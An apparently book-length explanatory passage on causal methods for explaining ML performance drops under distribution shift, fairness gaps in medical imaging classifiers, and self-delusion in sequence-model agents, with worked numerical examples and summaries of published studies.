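The weights become unstable when the two populations overlap poorly. Suppose only 10 of the source's 10,000 patients were older. Each would get a weight of 600, and the ten records together would make up 60% of the weighted total. One more wrong prediction among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 6 percentage points. If the source had no older patients, no weights could make up for their absence. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that every value that can occur at the target can also occur at the source.

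Even with good overlap, the estimates can require a lot of data. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with good overlap, the true share of P(Y | X) was 0.169. The typical error of the estimate (root mean squared error) was about 0.18 with 1,000 records, larger than the share itself, and about 0.04 with 50,000. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines reweighting with regression to get better estimates, which can also be used to compute Shapley values. Interpreting its results causally still requires that there be no unobserved confounding.

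### Tests with planted changes

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on changes they had made to the data themselves. In one test, they coloured pictures of handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the label 85% of the time and the shape 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on the colour. When they changed the link between colour and label, the method attributed the whole drop in performance to that change. For a second network, whose training was designed to resist such shortcuts, it attributed almost none of the drop to the same change, so the attribution depends on the model as well as the setting.

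Another test used faces generated from a graph with nine attributes, such as glasses or a moustache, and altered between one and six of the mechanisms behind them. About 90% of the mechanisms with the largest shares were the altered ones. That is a good result for one altered mechanism, where the method was always right, but less impressive for six, because picking six of the nine at random would get two thirds right on average. The test also supplied the number of altered mechanisms, which an engineer would not know in practice.

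In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used hospital records to train a model to predict deaths among intensive care patients in the Midwest, then applied it to patients in the South. They deliberately included too few older patients in the Midwestern training data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. They attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

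They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This confirms that age was worth attention, but not that its share was 29.5%, because that figure describes what would happen if the same model were used on different patients, whereas retraining changed the model and kept the patients the same. The two regions also differed in other ways, so nobody knew the true share for age. With only 250 records from the South, the estimate could be far off.

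### Tissue images from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image contains a tumour. The hospitals stain their samples differently, so the images from one look pink while those from another tend towards purple, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) illustrates. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes four networks that were trained on images from four of the hospitals and performed worse on images from the fifth. Their AUC was 7% lower on average, and their Brier score was 22% higher.

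Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each hospital and tested it at the other four. Their causal graph has an arrow from image to label because pathologists labelled the images by looking at them. They attributed most of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(X), the distribution of images, rather than in P(Y | X), which describes how pathologists would label a given image.

The models of Zhang and colleagues probably did worse at other hospitals because they had not been trained on images with those hospitals' colours. A model could also use colour as a shortcut, like the X-ray markers, if the hospitals had different proportions of cancer patients, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* suggests. This is unlikely to explain their result, because each of their models learned from a single hospital. In the standard version of the data, about half the images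 in every subset also contain tumours, according to *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023).

But the difference in colour also makes the details of the attribution hard to trust. If every source image is pink and every target image is purple, no weighting of the pink images will show how the model does on purple ones. Changing the training gives better evidence. The networks in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* did better at the fifth hospital after retraining with targeted alterations to the images. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved by adapting to unlabelled images from the new hospital.

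### Comparing only what the populations share

Cai and colleagues deal with poor overlap by comparing the source and the target only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an input at the source P and the target Q, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on that input in each place. They define a shared population S with

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

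and split the increase in loss into three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of meeting more of the hard inputs that both places have;
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of different outcomes for the same inputs;
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent at the source.

In the invented example, 36% of the shared population is older. Accuracy falls from 90% at the source to 87.6% in the shared population, then to 76% in the same population with the target's outcomes, and finally to 70% at the target. The changes in age account for 2.4 + 6 = 8.4 points and the change in outcomes for 11.6. These figures are close to the Shapley shares but don't equal them. Cai and colleagues say that other definitions of the shared population would be acceptable, and that their broad conclusions did not depend much on the choice.

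To turn source records into the shared population, the analyst weights them in proportion to q/(p + q), which can't exceed 1. If the source had only ten older patients among 10,000, they could no longer dominate the estimate, because less than 1% of the shared population would be older. The model's mistakes on older patients at the target would mostly be counted in the third term. But with so few older patients in the source for comparison, the analyst can't tell whether older patients were always hard to predict or whether their outcomes have changed.

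Which remedy is likely to help depends on which term is large. Cai and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and was right 61% of the time in Maryland. If the first term is large, developers can retrain on the West Virginia data with more weight on people who resemble Marylanders. If the second is large, they may need new labelled data from Maryland or additional features. If the third is large, they may need to survey groups that were rare in West Virginia.

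*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies this decomposition to language models that stand in for consumers in market research. Reweighting can correct for a simulated panel that contains too many young city dwellers, but not for a language model that overstates how much young city dwellers want to buy a product.

None of this requires a causal graph, because any joint distribution can be split into P(X) and P(Y | X), but these terms may not correspond to mechanisms. When the X-ray network from the previous section moves to a hospital with fewer sick patients, the only mechanism that changes is P(Y), but P(X) and P(Y | X) both change as a result. Cai and colleagues let the analyst check for this by using the label in place of X, but the analyst has to think of doing so.

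### Later methods

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the method of Zhang and colleagues to networks that outline lesions on brain scans. They used scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. When they trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's, they attributed a 7.4% drop in the overlap between outlines to the annotation and a 1.6% drop to the images. When they moved a network to a new centre, they attributed a 2.6% drop to the annotation and a 6.5% drop to the images.

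The expected mechanism received the larger share both times, but in all four cases the standard deviation was larger than the average. Gordaliza and colleagues leave a test against known answers to future work. A new annotator can also lower a network's score even if its outlines are as good as before, in which case the problem may be with the test.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for subgroups with a large drop in performance, since an average can hide them. They always switch P(X) first and P(Y | X) second, which would give 6 and 14 points in the invented example. If some subgroup is badly affected, they test whether a change in just a few variables could explain the drop. They flag a variable unless the data contradict that explanation, so with few records they may flag many unrelated variables.

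In one case, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% in accuracy when researchers moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, and they flagged the demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

| | Causal graph | Overlap | Order of changes |
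|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Known, with every variable recorded | Every target value must be possible at the source | Average of all orders |
| Cai and colleagues | Not needed | Compares outcomes only where both populations have data | Passes through the shared population |
| Gordaliza and colleagues | Known | As in Zhang's method, with enough scans to train the classifiers | Average of all orders |
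| Singh and colleagues | No detailed graph needed | Tests only subgroups above a minimum size in both populations | Inputs, then outcomes |

A fixed order can mislead when the analyst gives a special name to what is left at the end. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with credit scores, first tests whether changes in the borrowers explain a drop in performance and then calls the remainder "intrinsic model degradation". Under this rule, 14 of the 20 points in the invented example would be intrinsic. Yet the model is the same at both hospitals, and 4 of those 14 points arise only because the second hospital has more older patients.

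### Finding something to repair

Knowing that P(Y | X) has changed does not tell an engineer what to do, because very different events can produce the same change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. A drop in recorded activity may mean that customers are listening less, and more of them will leave. It may also mean that the software failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros. These customers are as loyal as before, so customers with zero recorded activity now leave less often than they used to, and P(Y | X) has changed even though nobody's behaviour has.

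To show this, the graph needs one more variable and an arrow from actual activity to recorded activity. Leest and colleagues simulated both events and tried to estimate the model's new F1 score without new labels. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label. Weighting is appropriate if the customers have changed, and transport if only the recording has. The table gives the average error of the estimates.

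| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one kind of event, but for the other it did worse than assuming no change. When both events occurred, neither method did better than assuming no change. It was impossible to tell from the recorded features alone which method to use, so Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the software that produces the features, for example by logging which records it failed to match.

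Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. A model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1% in accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital with a different population. Their tests identified the number of emergency department visits as a possible explanation for the changes in both P(X) and P(Y | X). They suspected that the variable meant something different at the second hospital, and found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently for this variable. After they corrected this, the change in P(X) no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Retraining the model on the second hospital's patients might also have raised its accuracy, but it would not have fixed the faulty data.

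## Why does a model err more often for some groups than for others?

A model can do worse for one group of people for many reasons, which call for different remedies. A natural suspicion is that its training data contained too few people from that group, as with the skin lesion classifiers that err more often on darker skin. Researchers have argued over several other possible causes since 2021, when a study reported that networks reading chest X-rays miss disease more often in groups that already tend to get worse care.

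### False all-clears

In that study, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks to recognise diseases on X-rays, or to answer "no finding" if they detected none. They were mainly interested in false all-clears, where the network answers "no finding" for a patient who is ill. They consider this potentially worse than naming the wrong disease, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor. If a hospital uses the network to decide whom to see first, a patient with a false all-clear has to wait. They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group s as

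P(answer is "no finding" | group s, disease on record)

They used three public collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14, which DeGrave and colleagues also used in their work on COVID-19. They also trained networks on all three together. The table shows which groups had the highest underdiagnosis rates.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Combined |
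|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 371,858 | 223,648 | 112,120 | 707,626 |
| Sex | Female | Female | Male | Female |
| Age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR also records race and insurance. In that collection, the rates of false all-clears were higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients insured through Medicaid, whose members often have low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. For example, Hispanic women received more false all-clears than white women.

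ChestX-ray14 is the exception, but there are two reasons to give it less weight. It comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying, and its test set had only 37 images of patients over 80 with no finding.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more false all-clears for the ill generally had fewer false alarms for the healthy, and concluded that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these groups. More erratic answers for these groups can't be the whole explanation, because they would increase both kinds of error. The result doesn't explain why the networks were biased towards "no finding" for some groups.

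### One cut-off for everyone

One possible reason is that some groups contain a higher proportion of healthy people. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) report that in CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, and to 15%, 14% and 21% of those under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used a single cut-off for all patients to turn the networks' scores into yes-or-no answers. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that this is bound to give different error rates in groups that differ this much.

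Suppose a certain appearance of the lungs is six times as common in patients without disease as in patients with it. For a white woman over 40, the odds of having no disease are 7 to 93 before anyone looks at the X-ray. Seeing this appearance multiplies the odds by 6, which makes the probability of no disease 31%. For a Black woman under 40, the odds start at 21 to 79, and the same appearance makes the probability 61%.

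With a cut-off of 50%, a network that has learned these probabilities will clear every young Black woman whose lungs look like this and none of the older white women whose lungs look the same. All the ill young women will get a false all-clear, although the network has estimated every probability correctly. The healthy young women will avoid a false alarm, so this also produces the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

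A network can only do this if the X-ray contains information about the patient's group, and it does. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained networks to predict the group from the image. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.92 for age (under 60 or not), 0.94 for race (white or non-white) and 0.98 for sex.

Another result from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues fits this explanation. Among patients given an all-clear, women tended to be ill less often than men, and younger patients less often than older ones. The researchers attribute this to differences in how common disease is in these groups.

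Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose 900 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and 500 of 1,000 younger ones. Among the older patients, the network clears 90 of the ill (10%) and 80 of the healthy, so 53% of its all-clears are wrong. Among the younger ones, it clears 100 of the ill (20%) and 450 of the healthy, so 18% of its all-clears are wrong. The network is thus twice as likely to miss an ill patient who is younger, even though its all-clears are more reliable for younger patients. If disease is more common in one group than in another, a network that makes any errors can't equalise the rate of false all-clears, the rate of false alarms and the share of all-clears that are wrong.

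Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even if disease is rarer in some, because patients whom the network misses are disadvantaged whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the harm may be the same, but want to know the cause because it determines the remedy. If the rates differ because disease is more common in some groups than in others, they suggest rebalancing the training data or adjusting the cut-offs.

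Using a separate cut-off for each group also has drawbacks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that separate cut-offs can easily equalise underdiagnosis but may create large differences in false alarms. The hospital must also know each patient's group, and the right cut-off is hard to estimate for small groups, such as people who share a particular race, sex and age.

### Errors in the records

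Adjusting the cut-off won't help if the records are wrong about who is ill. Doctors may have overlooked more disease in some groups than in others. Errors could also come from the program that extracted CheXpert's diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76, measured against radiologists' labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues point out that errors in recorded diagnoses can make a fair network look unfair, or an unfair one look fair. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients in an under-served group are ill, and doctors recorded 50 of these as healthy. A network that flags exactly the 200 ill patients will seem to raise 50 false alarms among the 850 patients recorded as healthy, a rate of 5.9%. A network that copies the doctors will score perfectly against the records while missing a quarter of the ill patients. In a group where doctors missed no ill patients, both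 networks would score perfectly, so the test would show a gap between the groups only for the network that was right about every patient.

That gap, though, is in false alarms. The under-served groups in the 2021 study mostly had fewer false alarms and more false all-clears, so errors of this kind in the test records can't by themselves make a fair network look like the ones in the study. If such errors in the training records had caused the networks to underdiagnose, the study would have understated the problem. For example, if a network misses 30 of the 150 patients recorded as ill, its measured miss rate is 20%. If it also misses the 50 ill patients the doctors overlooked, its true miss rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that their labels might contain the doctors' bias.

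Bernhardt and colleagues argue that blaming the networks for the measured gap is contradictory. It requires trusting the test records, but the training records came from the same random split, so they would be trustworthy too, and the networks would have had no bias to learn from the labels. This is a good objection to reading the measured gap as the exact size of the bias, but a weaker one to the claim that the bias exists, since partly wrong records distort the gap without making it meaningless.

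Jones and Glocker tested how wrong labels affect networks by relabelling a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. For each of eleven combinations of image collection and patient characteristic, they trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on unaltered labels. The wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy when patients' group was harder to predict from the images (an AUC below 0.9), but the mislabelled group lost more accuracy when it was easier to predict. Of the images they tested, chest X-rays made the group easiest to predict.

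Their explanation starts from a sum over groups g:

P(label | image) = Σ_g P(label | image, g) P(g | image)

Suppose an image indicates a true 60% chance of disease, and two groups are the same size. Such images are labelled "ill" 60% of the time in the correctly labelled group and 45% of the time in the mislabelled group. With a 50% threshold, a network that can't tell the groups apart will learn the average, 52.5%, and call such patients ill in both groups. If it can tell them apart, it will learn 60% and 45%, and miss the ill patients in the mislabelled group. Real doctors probably overlook faint signs more often than obvious ones, so random relabelling may not reproduce the harm caused by errors in real records.

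### Mild and severe cases

*Nature Medicine* published the critique by Bernhardt and colleagues, a second critique, and a reply to both. The second, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), called for comparisons that take confounders into account. A 2024 analysis of three large collections of chest X-rays supports this critique to some extent, finding that differences in age and in image features, such as the type and size of the abnormality, contributed to poorer performance for some racial groups. The implications of such a finding depend on why the groups differ in age and image features.

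In an invented example, a network misses 40% of mild cases of a lung disease and 10% of severe ones, whichever group the patient belongs to:

| | Mild cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% |
| Group B | 60% | 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% |

If the groups are equally large, 45% of all cases are mild. Adjusting for severity applies this share to both groups, so both have a miss rate of 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 10% = 23.5%, and the 9-point gap disappears.

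Suppose the groups are the patients of two clinics, and family doctors send people with alarming symptoms to clinic A. Severity then affects both the choice of clinic and the chance of a miss:

clinic ← severity → miss

Severity is a confounder, so the adjusted comparison is the right one. Sending a patient to the other clinic would not change the chance of a miss, and the network treats the patients of both clinics alike.

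Now suppose that the groups have different insurance. At the first visit, 60% of cases are mild in both groups. Insurer A pays for a second X-ray two weeks later, by which time half the mild cases have become severe, and the network reads the latest image. Insurer B pays for only one X-ray. Its patients get just as ill, but nobody takes the picture that would show it. The graph is now

insurance → severity on the image → miss

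Severity on the image is a mediator. Adjusting for it still gives a miss rate of 23.5% for both groups, which correctly shows that the network treats similar images alike. But if insurer B paid for a second X-ray, its patients' miss rate would fall from 28% to 19%. An analyst who reported only the adjusted figures would hide this effect of unequal access to care.

Even in the story of the two clinics, adjustment clears the network only of treating the groups differently. The gap depends on the network's weakness with mild cases as well as on the patients:

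gap = (0.6 − 0.3) × (40% − 10%) = 9 points

If engineers halved the miss rate for mild cases to 20%, the gap would shrink to 3 points, although the network would still treat both groups alike.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a program in which unequal access to care had such an effect. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but it instead predicted what each patient's care would cost. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care generally costs less. Of the patients whom the program selected for extra care, 17.7% were Black, and researchers estimated that correcting the bias would raise this to 46.5%. Comparing Black and white patients with the same predicted cost would probably have shown little difference in who was selected, because the program used predicted cost as its measure of illness.

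Adjustment, which reversed the comparison of the two advertisements, can also reveal unfair treatment. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical program that decides which teachers a school should fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose pupils started the year with low scores and the same share of those whose pupils started with high scores, so it does not seem to penalise teachers for having weak classes.

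But the neighbourhood affects both the pupils' scores and the program's decision. After adjusting for it, the rates are 13% for weak classes and 4.4% for strong ones.

### Three arrows from the group

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort the possible causes of such gaps in medical imaging by where the group enters the graph. In their basic graph, the disease affects the label and some features of the image, such as the shape of a skin lesion. The patient's group affects other features, such as skin colour. If there are no other connections, the group's features add nothing to what the disease features already reveal about the label:

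P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

This no longer holds if a path links the group to the disease, to the disease features or to the label. Each kind of link can be legitimate or unfair, and the remedies in the table are for the unfair links.

| Disparity | Extra arrow | Legitimate example | Unfair example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | group → disease | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease seems in each racial group | Collect more data or rebalance it |
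| Presentation | group → disease features | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Doctors in different places send patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease | Collect better data |
| Annotation | group → label | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | A program labels reports less accurately in one language than in another | Relabel everything by the same rules |

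In the skin clinic example, the data include only people who get to a clinic. Access is a collider, and selecting on it creates the association shown by the arrow in the table.

The earlier examples in this section cover all three kinds of disparity. The larger share of healthy patients among young women is a prevalence disparity, and diseases that doctors overlook in some groups are an annotation disparity. The insurer that pays for only one X-ray creates a presentation disparity, because its patients' disease looks milder on the image. Rebalancing the data might help with the prevalence disparity, but it would not correct the doctors' omissions or supply the missing X-rays.

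Jones and colleagues suggest deciding whether a link is fair by imagining an unbiased hospital where the model will be used and asking whether the link would still exist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, so a model should use it, and developers may even want to give the model the patient's age. The difference between the skin clinics should disappear. Deciding which links are fair is partly an ethical judgement, and it can't be determined from the data because a fair and an unfair graph can fit the same records.

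When a disease is harder to see in one group than in another (a presentation disparity), equal error rates may be impossible to achieve. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that a performance gap in such cases is not sufficient evidence that the model was badly trained.

One popular remedy is to train a network to discard everything that identifies the group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can't improve performance on test data with the same distribution as the training data. The method makes a difference only if the network would otherwise have used the group's features, and a well-trained network uses them only if they help to predict the label in the training data. Discarding them is harmless only if they don't help to predict the label in the test data. If the two distributions are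 the same, these conditions can't both hold.

The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited data. It leaves open whether discarding the group helps when the training records are biased and the test records are not, the case that matters if the aim is to undo past bias. The usual random split of one dataset into training and test sets can't test this, because both sets contain the same bias.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

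Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, divide an error gap according to the paths that produce it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program more often wrongly flagged African-Americans than white people. With x₁ for African-American, x₀ for white, ŷ for "flagged" and y for "did not reoffend", the gap is

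ER = P(ŷ | x₁, y) − P(ŷ | x₀, y)

The gap alone does not identify its source. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a population in which race, earlier convictions and another demographic characteristic always go together. One program uses only race, another only convictions, and a third only the other characteristic, yet all three have the same gap. The source matters in court because American anti-discrimination law requires a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity.

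Their decomposition moves from the error rate of white defendants to that of African-American defendants in three steps:

1. Take white defendants who did not reoffend, and have the program treat them as African-American while everything else about them stays the same. The change in the error rate is the direct part.
2. Give the same people the convictions they would have had if they had been African-American and had not reoffended. The further change is the indirect part.
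3. Replace them with actual African-American defendants who did not reoffend. The remaining change is the spurious part, which comes from characteristics that are associated with race but not caused by it.

The steps lead from one observed rate to the other, so the changes add up to the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim define the last two parts in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀, which is why their formula has minus signs:

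ER(x₀ → x₁) = ER_direct(x₀ → x₁) − ER_indirect(x₁ → x₀) − ER_spurious(x₁ → x₀)

The formula holds whatever equations produced the data. Applied to the mild and severe cases, with A as the starting group, it gives these miss rates:

| | Two clinics | Two insurers |
|---|---|---|
| A's patients as they are | 19% | 19% |
| The same patients, if the network took them for B's | 19% | 19% |
| The same patients, with the severity that belonging to B would cause | 19% | 28% |
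| B's patients as they are | 28% | 28% |

The direct part is zero in both stories. All 9 points are spurious in the story of the two clinics and indirect in the story of the two insurers. Clinic B's patients really are missed more often, even though the difference is called "spurious". The order of the steps is a convention, as it is for the drop in accuracy between two hospitals, and it affects the shares whenever the effects of the paths interact.

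### What the decomposition requires

To estimate the parts from ordinary records, the analyst needs the causal graph and a suitable set of variables C to adjust for. C has to include all the program's inputs that neither race nor reoffending affects. It must block every spurious path from race and reoffending to the remaining inputs, and it must not contain certain effects of those variables. For the direct part, the estimate is then

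Σ [P(ŷ | x₁, w, z) − P(ŷ | x₀, w, z)] P(w | x₀, c, y) P(c | x₀, y)

where z stands for the inputs that race and reoffending don't affect, w for the inputs other than race that they may affect, and the sum runs over all values of w and c. The bracket is easy to compute by running the program twice on the same person with only the entry for race changed. The other factors average the result over white defendants who did not reoffend.

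COMPAS does not meet these conditions. In Zhang and Bareinboim's graph, earlier convictions are both an input to the program and a cause of reoffending, and no set of variables can block the arrow from convictions to reoffending. Zhang and Bareinboim could therefore estimate the direct part only for classifiers that ignore convictions. They trained one such classifier to have almost no direct part, and its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted classifier that used convictions.

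The measure compares only people with the same outcome. Because the outcome is also a collider, this comparison creates associations that the analyst has to account for when looking for spurious paths.

A simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim shows why it can be worth splitting an error gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. They trained one classifier without restrictions and another that had to halve the total gap. The second classifier reduced the gap from −48 to −24 points with accuracy unchanged at 90.4%, but it did so by discriminating more strongly in the opposite direction. The direct part grew from 38 to 62 points, while the indirect and spurious parts together stayed at about −86. A third classifier, which had to halve each part separately, had the same gap of −24 points with a direct part of 19, and its accuracy was 90.1%.

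The indirect part is harder to interpret for race than for insurance. Nobody can observe which convictions a white defendant would have had as an African-American, and it is debatable what such a change would involve, since race affects where people grow up and how the police treat them. But Insurer B could start paying for a second X-ray for a random half of its patients and compare the miss rates between the two halves.

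## Why do sequence models take their own outputs as evidence?

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. The series might be the words of a text, or a driver's moves and what happened on the road after each one. Engineers can turn the model into an agent, a program that acts, by having it carry out the move it predicts a skilled person would make next. A language model that writes an answer word by word works this way.

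An agent's own actions become part of its input, which allows a kind of confounding that labelled X-rays don't have. The people in the training data often knew something that isn't in the model's input. Their actions were evidence of what they knew, and the model learns to use them that way. When the model later acts by itself, it treats its own actions as evidence of the same hidden fact, although it never had access to that fact. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe this error in *Shaking the foundations* and call it self-delusion.

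### Two boxes

In their smallest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O what they find. The graph has three arrows, Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O, so there is a backdoor path from the action to the outcome:

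A ← Θ → O

A model that only watches can't tell in advance which box the expert will open. But once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

and the model predicts a prize with probability 1. This is correct, because every recording ends with a prize.

When the model has to act, it gives each box a probability of ½, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on A = 1 as before, it again predicts a prize with probability 1. But a random choice is not evidence of where the prize is, and the box will contain the frog half the time.

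The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention. It replaces the expert's rule for choosing with one that doesn't depend on Θ. If the new rule opens box 1 with probability q wherever the prize is, q cancels:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

On the graph, the arrow from Θ to A has gone, and the backdoor path with it. The adjustment formula then gives the chance of a prize:

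P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | A = 1, θ) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The zero in the last line comes from the rules of the game. It could not have come from the recordings, because the expert never opened the wrong box and so no recording shows what happens when someone does. Even if the recordings included Θ, they would lack one of the combinations that adjustment requires.

If the model observes Θ, for instance from a label on the box with the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same answer because holding Θ fixed blocks the backdoor path. The same is true if no hidden variable affects both the actions and the outcomes, which is why Ortega and colleagues say that self-delusion can't arise without one. They expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings, where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

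Whether the model is wrong to treat its own action as evidence also depends on the direction of the causal arrow between the action and Θ. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player pointed at, the action would cause Θ, and the model would be right to predict a prize after its own choice.

### Outcomes that fail to correct the mistake

An agent that can try repeatedly might be expected to notice its error. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After an action a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating are

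- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which counts the choice itself as evidence. The table shows the probability, after one try, that the chosen machine is the best. It was 20% before the try.

| | Machine paid out | Machine did not pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the choice | 82% | 33% |
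| Treating the choice as an intervention | 43% | 8% |

When a model conditions on its own choice of machine, the odds in that machine's favour rise even if it fails to pay out, because the choice multiplies them by six and the failure divides them by only three.

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, one run settled on the best machine. Another chose the same wrong machine 19 times, although it paid out only five times, and the third mostly chose a different wrong machine. With interventions, all three runs ended up choosing the best machine most of the time. Three runs can only illustrate the difference, but the calculation shows why the wrong choices persisted.

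### Training that includes the model's own actions

Someone who has the equations can simply leave out the factor P(a | θ). A trained network is a single function from past items to predictions, and nobody can delete a factor from it, so the training has to produce the right function. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model gives a probability to each action that the expert might take.
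2. It draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows Θ, reveals what they would have done. The model's penalty is −log P(expert's action).
4. The game continues from the model's action, and the expert's action plays no further part.

The model also learns to predict observations in the ordinary way, from what really happens. Since the past actions are now the model's own, they contain no private information about Θ, so the predictions with the lowest average penalty treat past actions as interventions. In the box game, half the model's choices reveal a frog, so it learns to predict a prize with probability ½.

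This requires an expert who is available during training, and recordings can't replace one. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The engineers also can't switch to a recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been in a different box that time. The problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left open how to train such an agent from recordings alone.

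*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model doesn't need the expert if it can act and see real outcomes. The model's choices don't depend on the hidden fact, so they work like a randomised experiment. Retraining on the results teaches the model the average outcome over all values of the hidden fact, which is what the adjustment formula calculates.

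One test of this used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Each of the first ten switches has the same correct setting in every game, while the last five get new random settings each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small network could learn the first ten settings from the experts' games, but it also learned that the lock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches.

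They measured the delusion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence was 1.3863, the value for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. After further training on the network's own games, it fell to 0.1773. The network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training had mainly made it less overconfident. A network that learned only from random play succeeded in 0.05% of games, so the experts' recordings were still very useful.

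### Mistaking one's own future moves

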